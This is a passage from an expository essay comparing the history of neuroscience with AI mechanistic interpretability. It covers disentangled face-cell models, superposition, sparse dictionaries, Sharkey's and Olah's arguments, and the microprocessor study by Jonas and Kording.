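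Higgins and colleagues measured how well cells and units matched by predicting each cell's firing from all the network's units. The score was high if one unit accounted for nearly all of the prediction and low if many contributed equally. The β-VAE scored higher than every alternative, including Chang and Tsao's face dimensions and a network trained to recognise faces. It scored about as well as small groups of the monkeys' own cells used in place of the network's units. Across 400 versions of the β-VAE, the more disentangled a version was, the better it matched the cells, with a correlation of 0.96.

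Replacing the cells with random mixtures of cells, as a control, sharply lowered the score. This supports the idea that the cells' own axes are special, but it is a weaker test than a rotation because all the weights in the mixtures were positive. Even if the original cells were uncorrelated, two such mixtures would correlate at about 0.64. The mixtures therefore resembled one another far more than the cells did, which could have lowered the score even if the cells' own axes were not special.

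The β-VAE also captured only part of what the cells respond to. Only about a tenth of the cells had a single unit that explained more than half as much of the variation in their responses as all 50 of Chang and Tsao's dimensions together. Still, by matching just 12 cells to 12 units, the researchers could roughly reconstruct faces that the network had not seen in training.

Soulos and Isik (2024) extended the approach to people in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network* and found that disentangled units predicted fMRI responses to faces well. Some evidence also points to single-cell axes outside the face patches. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes cells in V4, an intermediate visual area, whose responses rise gradually from the images that excite them least to those that excite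 them most. It is not yet known whether many V4 cells share a small set of axes.

### Why a neuron might carry one factor

Whittington and Dorrell first made their argument from non-negative firing rates and energy costs in a 2022 paper with two colleagues. A small invented example shows how these constraints could lead separate neurons to encode independent factors.

Suppose two neurons must carry two factors, s₁ and s₂, each of which varies evenly between −1 and 1. With one factor per neuron, the rates are 1 + s₁ and 1 + s₂, because each neuron needs a baseline of 1 to stay above zero. If the neurons mix the factors, the rates are

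b + (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and b + (s₁ − s₂)/√2

Both factors can be at their extremes at the same time, so the baseline b has to be √2, or about 1.41. If energy use is the average squared rate summed over both neurons, mixing uses 75 per cent more energy.

| | One factor per neuron | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Factors vary independently | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| Factors are never both extreme | 2.33 | 1.33 |

If rates could be negative, neither scheme would need a baseline, and the energy use of both would be 0.67. Energy use alone is therefore no reason to prefer one set of axes.

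In the bottom row, the sizes of s₁ and s₂ never add up to more than 1. A neuron that carries one factor still needs a baseline of 1, since that factor can reach −1 when the other is zero. A mixed neuron now needs a baseline of only 0.71, so mixing takes less activity. A brain under these constraints could therefore contain both single-factor and mixed neurons, depending on how the factors occur together in the world.

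In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) proved a related result for networks trained to classify. Each neuron ends up representing one underlying factor if activations can't be negative, the network uses as little energy as possible, and it has exactly as many neurons as there are factors. The proof also assumes that the factors are never negative and follow a particular distribution within each class. In simulations, networks with non-negative units slowly approached this arrangement, while those without the restriction kept mixing the factors. Dropping the assumption of non-negative factors substantially weakened the effect.

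If this explains real neurons, the cells with the clearest meanings should be the most likely to have counterparts in other brains. Zhou and Klindt found this pattern in all 12 comparisons between vision networks, and a weaker version in language models. They then compared 58 cells from one monkey's inferior temporal cortex with 110 from another's, using responses to 3,200 images. The correlation between a cell's interpretability and the strength of its best match in the other monkey was 0.16 or 0.14, depending on which monkey's cells they started from. Neither correlation was statistically significant, so the monkey data give the theory little support so far.

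### Are combinations clearer than cells?

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the 159 face cells from Higgins and colleagues' 2021 study and reached a different conclusion. They found directions across several cells that were easier to interpret than the individual cells and better matched the β-VAE's disentangled units.

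To find these directions, they used K-means, which groups images that evoke similar patterns of activity and takes the centre of each group as a direction. They scored each direction by using another artificial network to measure how similar its five most exciting images looked. In a second test, a program was given nine images that strongly excited a direction and had to pick which of two new images would excite that direction more.

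They first tried this on 256 neurons in an early layer of a vision network. The K-means directions scored better than both the neurons and the directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Most sums of two neurons scored worse than the better neuron of the pair, so simply combining neurons was not enough. The researchers then applied K-means to the face cells, to recordings from 449 sites in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, and to fMRI scans of eight people who had each seen at least 9,000 photographs. In all three data sets, the directions were easier to interpret than single cells, sites or voxels. In the fMRI data, they also carried over better from one person to another and from one session to the next.

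Klindt and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain might use superposition, but the measure can score combinations of cells higher even without superposition. Suppose one cell responds only to redness and another only to roundness. The images that most excite the redness cell might show a fire engine, a dress and a strawberry. A K-means group of things that are both red and round might contain tomatoes, cherries and red balls, which look much more alike. The group would get the higher score, although both cells have a clear meaning and there are no more features than cells.

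Combinations of cells also have an advantage over single cells because averaging reduces noise. If 16 cells carry the same signal with independent noise, their average has a quarter of the noise of one cell, so its most exciting images will be more consistent. This could also help explain why the directions carried over better between people and sessions.

Another reason for caution is that the same gap between neurons and K-means directions appeared in an untrained network, so training did not create it. Training did change what the directions captured, from simple properties such as colour towards object category. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar failure for SAEs. Researchers can compare a trained network with an untrained copy, but they have no such copy of a monkey's cortex, so they would need another control,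 such as simulated cells that respond to simple properties of the images.

### Dictionaries for brain activity

A group at Harvard's Kempner Institute has applied a kind of sparse autoencoder, called DUNL, directly to neural recordings (Ba 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability*). Its dictionary contains short patterns of firing over time instead of directions across neurons. DUNL models a cell's expected activity as a sum of these patterns, each starting at a certain moment and scaled up or down. The network's layers carry out the steps of a search for the best sparse description.

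This helps with cells whose responses to different things overlap in time. Dopamine neurons respond both to how noticeable an event is and to how valuable it is. Suppose a cell fires 4 extra spikes for any noticeable reward, then 6 more for a large reward or 1 more for a small one. The totals of 10 and 5 mix the two responses, but a dictionary with two patterns could separate them on a single trial. Ba reports that DUNL separated the two components in real dopamine neurons. It also detected whisker stimulation from activity in the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and found distinct responses to odours in the olfactory cortex.

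DUNL can therefore separate the mixed responses of a single cell, but doing so is not evidence of superposition, which requires more features than cells. A person still has to label the patterns, and Ba asks whether those patterns are the true components. He proposes studying brains and networks as they work through puzzles and games, because clear rules would narrow down the procedures they might be using.

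*Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) reports components in fMRI data for faces, places, bodies, text and food in the ventral stream, the visual pathway that runs along the lower side of the brain. A pathway on the side of the brain had components for social interactions, implied motion and hand actions. Components in the dorsal stream, which runs along the top, were harder to interpret. Several of the components match what earlier research had found in the same areas, a useful check that is available for few language model dictionaries. However, each voxel contains many neurons, so the method could be separating features that different neurons in the same voxel already encode separately.

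Several other studies use brain data but fit the dictionary to an artificial network. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies an SAE to a transformer trained on neural recordings. *Disentangling Superpositions* (Zeng and Gallant, 2025) turns a language model's features into a sparse set of concepts and uses them to predict fMRI responses to stories. The predictions were as accurate as those from ordinary features, and the weights showed which concepts each voxel responded to, such as time, space or number.

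In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026) replaced the neurons of vision networks with SAE latents. This typically improved predictions of one network from another, and of brain responses. The result suggests that the networks' neurons had obscured features that the brain also represents. The researchers did not fit a dictionary to brain recordings, so the result doesn't show that the brain's neurons obscure these features too. It is compatible with Khosla's earlier finding of shared axes, since neurons can be better axes than random directions without being the best ones.

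### Has anyone found superposition in the brain?

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* that there is ample evidence for superposition in neural networks. The evidence is much weaker for brains, partly because neuroscientists can record only a small share of the cells. Finding 300 features in the activity of 159 face cells would not show that the brain area represents more features than it has neurons, because it contains far more cells than the electrodes reached. Some of the unrecorded cells might each represent one of those features clearly.

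Voxels can create the appearance of superposition even when no neuron mixes features. If five groups of neurons each respond to a different feature, and each group is spread unevenly over the same three voxels, the scanner records only three numbers, and the five features appear as overlapping directions.

The number of stimuli is also small by the standards of language models, where Ghosh and colleagues found 5 million activations too few for a stable dictionary. The monkeys in the face experiment saw 2,100 pictures, three to five times each. A large dictionary fitted to so few pictures could give many of them their own latent, which would make the results look very easy to interpret.

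The responses are noisy too. In that experiment, researchers counted spikes for 300 milliseconds after each picture appeared. A cell firing at 20 spikes per second would produce 6 spikes on average. If its spikes follow Poisson statistics, the average count over four presentations would typically be off by about 1.2 spikes, or 20 per cent. Superposition predicts that a cell will respond slightly to a second feature, but a response that small would be hard to distinguish from chance.

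Recording more cells and showing more pictures would help with all of these problems, but researchers would also need to test whether the brain reads the overlapping directions separately. They could stimulate a group of cells along one direction and check whether the animal's behaviour changes for that feature but not for the others stored in the same cells.

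## How closely the two histories match

Neuroscientists have little direct evidence that brains use superposition, so the main reason to treat their field as a precedent for AI interpretability is that ideas in the two fields changed in a similar way. Researchers in both fields first looked for meaning in single units and later gave more weight to groups of units.

| Finding or claim | Neuroscience | Artificial networks |
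|---|---|---|
| Single units respond to things people can name | 1953–1972 | 2012–2017 |
| Meaning lies in many units together | 1949, 1986 | 1986, 2013 |
| Sparse dictionaries | 1996 | 2022–2024 |
| Single units respond to both pictures and words for one subject | 2005 | 2021 |
| Single units mix several things | 1998–2013 | 2016–2020 |
| Something larger than one unit is fundamental | 2015–2021 | 2020 |
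| Activity forms rings, curves or rotations | 2012–2019 | 2024–2025 |

Both fields found nameable units early and curved structures late, but they made the discoveries in between in a different order. In neuroscience, Olshausen and Field published their dictionary nine years before anyone reported the Jennifer Aniston cell. In artificial networks, researchers described CLIP's Spider-Man neuron before they fitted dictionaries to language models.

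Some of the other comparisons depend on which date one picks. Sharkey, in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), traces observations of mixed selectivity back to perhaps 1998, before concept cells, but the best-known study, by Rigotti and colleagues, appeared in 2013, after them. Polysemantic neurons came before CLIP's Spider-Man neuron, so the order is the same in both histories only if one uses the earlier date.

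Both fields moved back and forth between single neurons and populations rather than progressing steadily from one to the other. Donald Hebb proposed his assemblies in 1949, and Hinton and his colleagues made their case for distributed representations in 1986, decades before anyone spoke of a population doctrine. Quian Quiroga and his colleagues found concept cells after most researchers had dismissed grandmother cells. Similarly, in artificial networks, the CLIP study came three years after Morcos and colleagues had warned against relying on selective units. These reversals are one of the closer matches between the two histories.

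Much of the neuroscience is also too recent to be a precedent, because the two fields have been changing at the same time since about 2012. Rigotti's study of mixed selectivity and Szegedy's study of random directions both appeared in 2013. Olah and colleagues called features fundamental in 2020. Saxena and Cunningham had made a similar claim for neural populations a year earlier, and Ebitz and Hayden's review followed a year later. Only the older neuroscience, from feature detectors to sparse coding, came early enough to serve as a guide.

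### Why each field looked beyond the neuron

CCN's *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), the outline of a conference session, gives two reasons why neuroscientists turned to populations. New equipment let them record many cells at once, and single cells had failed to explain much of cognition. The first reason is weaker than it may seem, because the best-known studies of reaching and of coloured dots relied largely on cells recorded one or a few at a time.

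New instruments explain even less of the shift away from single neurons in artificial networks, because Le and colleagues could already read every unit in their network in 2012. Researchers looked beyond neurons because many of them, like the one that responded to both cat faces and car fronts, had no single meaning. So the failure of single units led both fields to look beyond them, while better recording mattered only in neuroscience.

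The two fields also differ in whether they look for nameable units. Neuroscientists who study a rotation or a line of states don't expect every direction in the space to have a name, whereas interpretability researchers built sparse autoencoders to recover nameable units. A few hundred active latents out of millions closely resemble the small selection of active cells in Barlow's fourth dogma. In this respect, dictionary learning brought interpretability closer to Barlow's doctrine than to the population doctrine.

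*From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), a paper on what large AI models could do for brain science, compares the cat neuron and the Golden Gate Bridge feature with the human cells for Jennifer Aniston and the Sydney Opera House. The comparison is fair as a description of what each responds to. But the Aniston cell is a single neuron, while the Golden Gate feature is a direction across many units, which researchers found by training a second network. The feature's clear meaning is therefore not evidence about whether the model's own neurons have clear meanings.

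### A shared error?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two fields followed remarkably similar paths and made the same mistake. Researchers found something they could interpret, such as a face cell or an object detector, and were tempted to treat it as a mechanism. But a mechanism also includes what each part does and how the parts work together to produce the behaviour.

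Hu and colleagues draw six principles from this history, numbered from 0 to 5. Principle 0 is that every result depends on how researchers measure it. In activation patching, for example, researchers copy activity from one run of a model into another and see what changes. The result can vary with how they altered the input and scored the output.

Principle 1 is to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the rest of the population carries the same information, and one who finds a pattern across the population should check whether a few neurons are enough to explain the behaviour.

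Principle 2 is to distinguish the information a system contains from the information it uses. A computer program can use activity in many parts of a person's visual system to decode what kind of object they are looking at. Yet Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues found in 2018 that activity in only some of those parts predicts how people categorise the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that they don't need for the task they were trained on.

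Principle 3 is that showing a part matters is different from knowing what it does. When experimenters briefly silence one of the song areas in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing suffers at once. When they destroy the area, the singing suffers but later recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits further along, which made the area look more necessary than it was. Removing an attention head from a language model can mislead researchers in the opposite direction, because later parts of the model may partly compensate, making the head look less important than it normally is.

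Principle 4 is to work out how the parts depend on one another. While a mouse waits to make a movement, the activity of cells on both sides of its frontal cortex predicts the movement. In 2016, Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, and its activity quickly returned to the expected pattern. When they silenced both sides, the pattern had not returned by the end of the wait. It took both experiments to show that each side can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

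Principle 5 is to look for what stays the same across networks or training runs, and then reconsider the choice of unit. Hu and colleagues cite sparse autoencoders, whose unstable latents fall within regions that recur from run to run. For some purposes, the region may be a better unit than the latent.

The warning is good advice whether or not the histories match, but it describes some neuroscientists better than others. It fits Konorski's reading of the early face cells but not Gross's, and Barlow's first dogma already called for describing how cells affect one another. More often, the problem was that nobody tested what the selective cells did.

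Interpretability researchers may have repeated neuroscientists' error, but they checked it much sooner, because setting an artificial neuron to zero takes almost no effort. Afraz and colleagues stimulated face-selective sites in 2006, 34 years after Gross's 1972 report. Zhou and colleagues removed single units from AlexNet one year after Network Dissection had labelled such units as detectors.

### Inherited ideas

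Another explanation for the resemblance, from the interpretability researcher Sharkey, is that mechanistic interpretability took nearly all of its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism. Sharkey therefore argues that the field has always had a paradigm, meaning an agreed set of these, although people often say it has none yet. Connectionism studies minds through networks of simple units, as in the 1986 chapter on distributed representations.

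His list of inherited concepts includes the idea that networks represent things, that many neurons can share a representation, and that simple representations build up into abstract ones. The methods also have precedents in neuroscience. Researchers who collect the images that most excite an artificial neuron are doing roughly what Hubel and Wiesel did with slits of light, and ablating part of a network resembles burning or cooling part of a brain. The standards for what counts as a result carried over too, since a neuron that responds to Donald Trump counts for much the same reason as a cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston.

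If the two histories match because both fields asked the same questions with the same methods, the match is weak evidence that brains and artificial networks are alike. Fields that work the same way tend to report similar answers and meet similar problems. Sparse dictionaries are the clearest example. They appear in both histories because researchers took the method from one field and applied it in the other.

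But interpretability researchers did not take up everything neuroscientists had learned. Sharkey divides interpretability into two waves. The first began in about 2012 and ran into a crisis when researchers found that many neurons were polysemantic. Neuroscientists already knew about mixed selectivity, so he calls the surprise a "curious deviation" from what the field should have inherited. The second wave began in 2022 with superposition and sparse dictionaries. He thinks it entered a crisis in 2025 over problems such as feature splitting, absorption and disappointing results at Google DeepMind.

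Polysemantic neurons are better evidence of a real similarity than the dictionaries are. Researchers expected each neuron to have one meaning and found mixtures, so they were not just seeing what ideas borrowed from neuroscience had led them to expect. The similarity is still loose, because polysemanticity is not the same as mixed selectivity, although Sharkey treats "mixed selectivity" as the neuroscientists' name for it.

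A commenter on Sharkey's post, who has a background in neuroscience, doubted that the similarities are deep. Many of the supposedly inherited ideas date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and AI were harder to separate. Hinton, for example, worked for a time in a psychology department. The commenter added that almost every science studies things by increasing or decreasing them, so interpretability researchers would surely have invented ablation even if computational neuroscience had never existed. The commenter found a few narrower parallels more convincing, such as reducing the dimensions of activation space to look for cycles.

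The objection works well against ablation but less well against sparse autoencoders, whose training objective is almost the same as Olshausen and Field's. It also suggests that much of what the two fields share may come from the 1986 chapter, not from neuroscience alone. The chapter was about artificial units, and its ideas later shaped arguments in both fields.

Sharkey had blamed slow progress in computational neuroscience on how hard brains are to study. Adam Shai, another commenter, thought the field also lacked the right framework. As weak evidence, he pointed to how far the inherited framework had taken researchers with language models, on which they had been able to run easy experiments for several years. Sharkey answered that current ideas are probably closer to the right ones than Shai believes, and that slow progress doesn't show how far away researchers should look for better ones.

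Sharkey suggests taking apart a network's weights instead of its activations. In this method, called parameter decomposition, researchers look for simple components that add up to the network's weights, with only a few needed for any one input. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should make no difference on inputs unrelated to the sky. Shai objected that this looks like the existing approach with weights in place of activations. Sharkey accepted that it keeps most of the existing ideas, and said he had not called it a new paradigm.

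Parameter decomposition has no close counterpart in neuroscience. Sharkey suspects this is because the strength of a synapse is much harder to measure than the firing of a cell. If parameter decomposition works, the history of neuroscience will be a poor guide to what comes next in interpretability.

### Olah's advantages

Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists six reasons why artificial networks are easier to understand than brains. He thought interpretability researchers should exploit these advantages as ruthlessly as possible, because brilliant neuroscientists had worked for decades and had only begun to understand the brain.

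Researchers can record the response of every neuron in an artificial network to millions of images, without noise. They can read the strength of every connection, which even a complete wiring map of a brain would not show. They can remove neurons, force them to fire or rewrite their weights, and they can keep returning to the same network. Olah and his colleagues all know neuron 4c:447 in InceptionV1 as a car detector, whereas a physiologist soon loses access to a cell and nobody else can record from it.

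The other two advantages concern vision networks in particular. InceptionV1 applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so its early layers have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain. Researchers can also start with random noise and adjust it until it strongly excites a neuron. If a whole dog's head appears, rather than just an ear, Olah takes this as evidence that the neuron responds to the whole head.

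These two have held up less well than the rest. A language model also reuses its weights at every token, but Llama 3.1 8B still has far too many distinct neurons for a team to study one by one. Hu and colleagues cite later work showing that generated images can be compelling but only weakly related to what the network computes.

The remaining advantages are real, but they have not yet produced a mature science. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative and more reliant on human judgement than on compact mathematical laws. The field also has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Olah's list gives good reasons to expect faster progress than in neuroscience, but it doesn't describe what a finished explanation would look like.

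Olah made a related argument to neuroscientists in 2026, in a video keynote at Cosyne, a computational and systems neuroscience conference in Lisbon. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's account, reports that he repeatedly asked the audience for help in understanding language models. As the attendee reconstructs the argument, brains and language models both have neurons, and language models are easier to study, so if researchers can't understand a language model, they probably can't understand a brain either. Olah also said that people had two to three years to influence how AI affects the world.

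The attendee didn't think the talk was well received. The audience applauded an openly hostile question, and some people posted memes about the talk in the conference chat. The attendee agreed with both of Olah's arguments but thought Olah had misjudged his listeners. Ten years earlier, neuroscience had attracted both people who wanted to understand intelligence of any kind and people who wanted to understand brains. Many of the people most interested in intelligence had since moved to AI. The attendee now cared more about the intelligence of worms than about superhuman intelligence.

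This is one person's impression of one evening, but it suggests that neuroscientists may accept the comparison and still not want to work on language models. They may have been reacting more to Olah's urgency, or to a company's appeal for their help, than to his claim that the two subjects are alike.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much complete access to a system helps researchers understand it. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every transistor while the chip started up one of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*. They counted each switch from off to on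 as a spike.

They first disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 1,565 made no difference. Another 186 were necessary for only one game, so a neuroscientist might conclude that the chip has transistors specialized for *Donkey Kong*.

The processor has no transistor specific to one game, but simple arithmetic shows how an experiment could suggest that it does. Suppose one game adds 3 and 1 as it starts, while another adds 2 and 1. In binary, the first sum is 11 + 01 = 100, which requires carrying a 1, and the second is 10 + 01 = 11, which doesn't. If a faulty transistor stops the carrying, the first game gets 2 instead of 4 and may crash, while the second runs normally. The transistor does the same job in every program, but the experiment makes it look specific to the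 first game.

People can make the same mistake with artificial networks. When Zhou and colleagues removed the bed unit, accuracy fell most for the hostel class. Someone who knew only that result might have called the unit a hostel unit.

Jonas and Kording also plotted tuning curves for a chip's transistors. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the most recent pixel, although none of the examples they showed had a direct role in setting it. The curves looked like those of real neurons and were just as easy to misread. The same procedure has thus found tuned units in a brain, an artificial network and a chip that engineers designed on quite different principles, which strengthens the worry about inherited methods.

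Population methods did somewhat better. The researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six dimensions and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some dimensions closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings were correct but revealed little about how the chip processes information. A method for inferring which parts of the chip influence others found some of the real connections and missed others.

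An engineer would say that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses parts such as adders and registers to carry it out. None of the methods produced that description, even though the researchers had perfect data.

*Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), a blog post about the study, notes that The Economist called neuroscience's toolkit "faulty" on its cover. Jonas and Kording were more careful, warning against generalising from chips to brains, which have noisier parts with far more inputs. But they saw little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

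*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that Jonas and Kording's study of a chip had enough data but lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs, and that AI interpretability repeats the mistake with its probes, attention maps and patching. Jonas and Kording partly agree, writing that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. The criticism of interpretability is fair where researchers only find correlations, but less fair to the work on curve detectors, in which Olah and colleagues proposed how the neurons work and then tested the proposal by building replacements by hand.

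Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes an experiment that Jonas and Kording didn't try. Researchers could change the voltage at one transistor and watch its output, then do the same with a handful, to discover the chip's logic gates. They could then work up to an adder and eventually to the whole chip. With complete access this might well succeed, so Jonas and Kording's study is a stronger argument against applying standard methods unchanged than against Olah's hope of using every advantage.

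Benster doubts that the same strategy would work on a brain, because nobody knows whether a brain divides into modules as a chip does. Experiments on young zebrafish give some reason for caution. When Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed small groups of cells with a laser, the fish usually still swam, though somewhat differently. Destroying one area that researchers thought important for swimming even made the fish swim more often. An artificial network is probably more like the fish than the chip in this respect, since nobody designed its parts and it tends to lose only some of its accuracy when it loses a unit.

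That is one reason to test neuroscience's methods on artificial networks instead, as Lindsay (2022) proposes in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*. These networks learn complex tasks, roughly resemble brains, and let researchers observe and change everything. But nobody has a correct explanation of a large trained network to check the results against, as engineers do for the chip. Researchers could avoid this problem by using small networks they already understand, but a method that works on those might still fail on a large one.

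### Connections or spaces?

Neuroscientists also disagree about what a finished explanation should contain. In 2021 David Barack and John Krakauer named two views after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, and John Hopfield, who showed how networks of simple units can compute. On the Sherringtonian view, an explanation of thinking describes particular neurons, the connections between them and how each neuron transforms its input. On the Hopfieldian view, an explanation describes a space of possible states and how the brain moves through that space or converts it into another.

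Both views allow for neurons and populations, but they disagree about which come first in an explanation. Barack and Krakauer compare this to a ball breaking a window. The window broke because the ball was moving fast, and the throw matters only because it explains the ball's speed. For a Hopfieldian, single neurons are like the throw. They explain how the brain produces the space, and the space explains the behaviour.

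Barack and Krakauer side with the Hopfieldian view for cognition. One of their examples is Rigotti's finding that the dimensionality of prefrontal activity fell when monkeys made mistakes. Dimensionality is a property of the population, so no account of a single cell could include it. Place cells and grid cells are harder for their view to explain, because each cell has a clear meaning by itself. They reply that the surrounding population may produce these cells' responses, and that a cell whose firing matches a location doesn't necessarily compute that location.

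Interpretability has both Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian methods. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) distinguishes mechanistic interpretability, which builds explanations up from circuits, from representation engineering, in which researchers start with a model's overall representations and try to control them. Tracing a path through particular neurons, as Arora and colleagues did for verbs, is Sherringtonian, and so is the work on sparse models whose few connections researchers can read. Linear probes, steering along a direction and the study of days arranged on a circle are closer to the Hopfieldian view.

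Sparse autoencoders have features of both views. A latent is a direction in a space, but circuit tracing treats latents as nodes and draws connections between them, as a Sherringtonian would with cells. The study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku needed both views, because its explanation depends on the shape of a curve and on the particular attention heads that rotate it.

The better view may even differ between parts of one transformer. The residual stream has no built-in privileged basis, so an explanation of it can mostly leave out individual axes, but explaining an MLP layer's nonlinear step has to involve the neurons.
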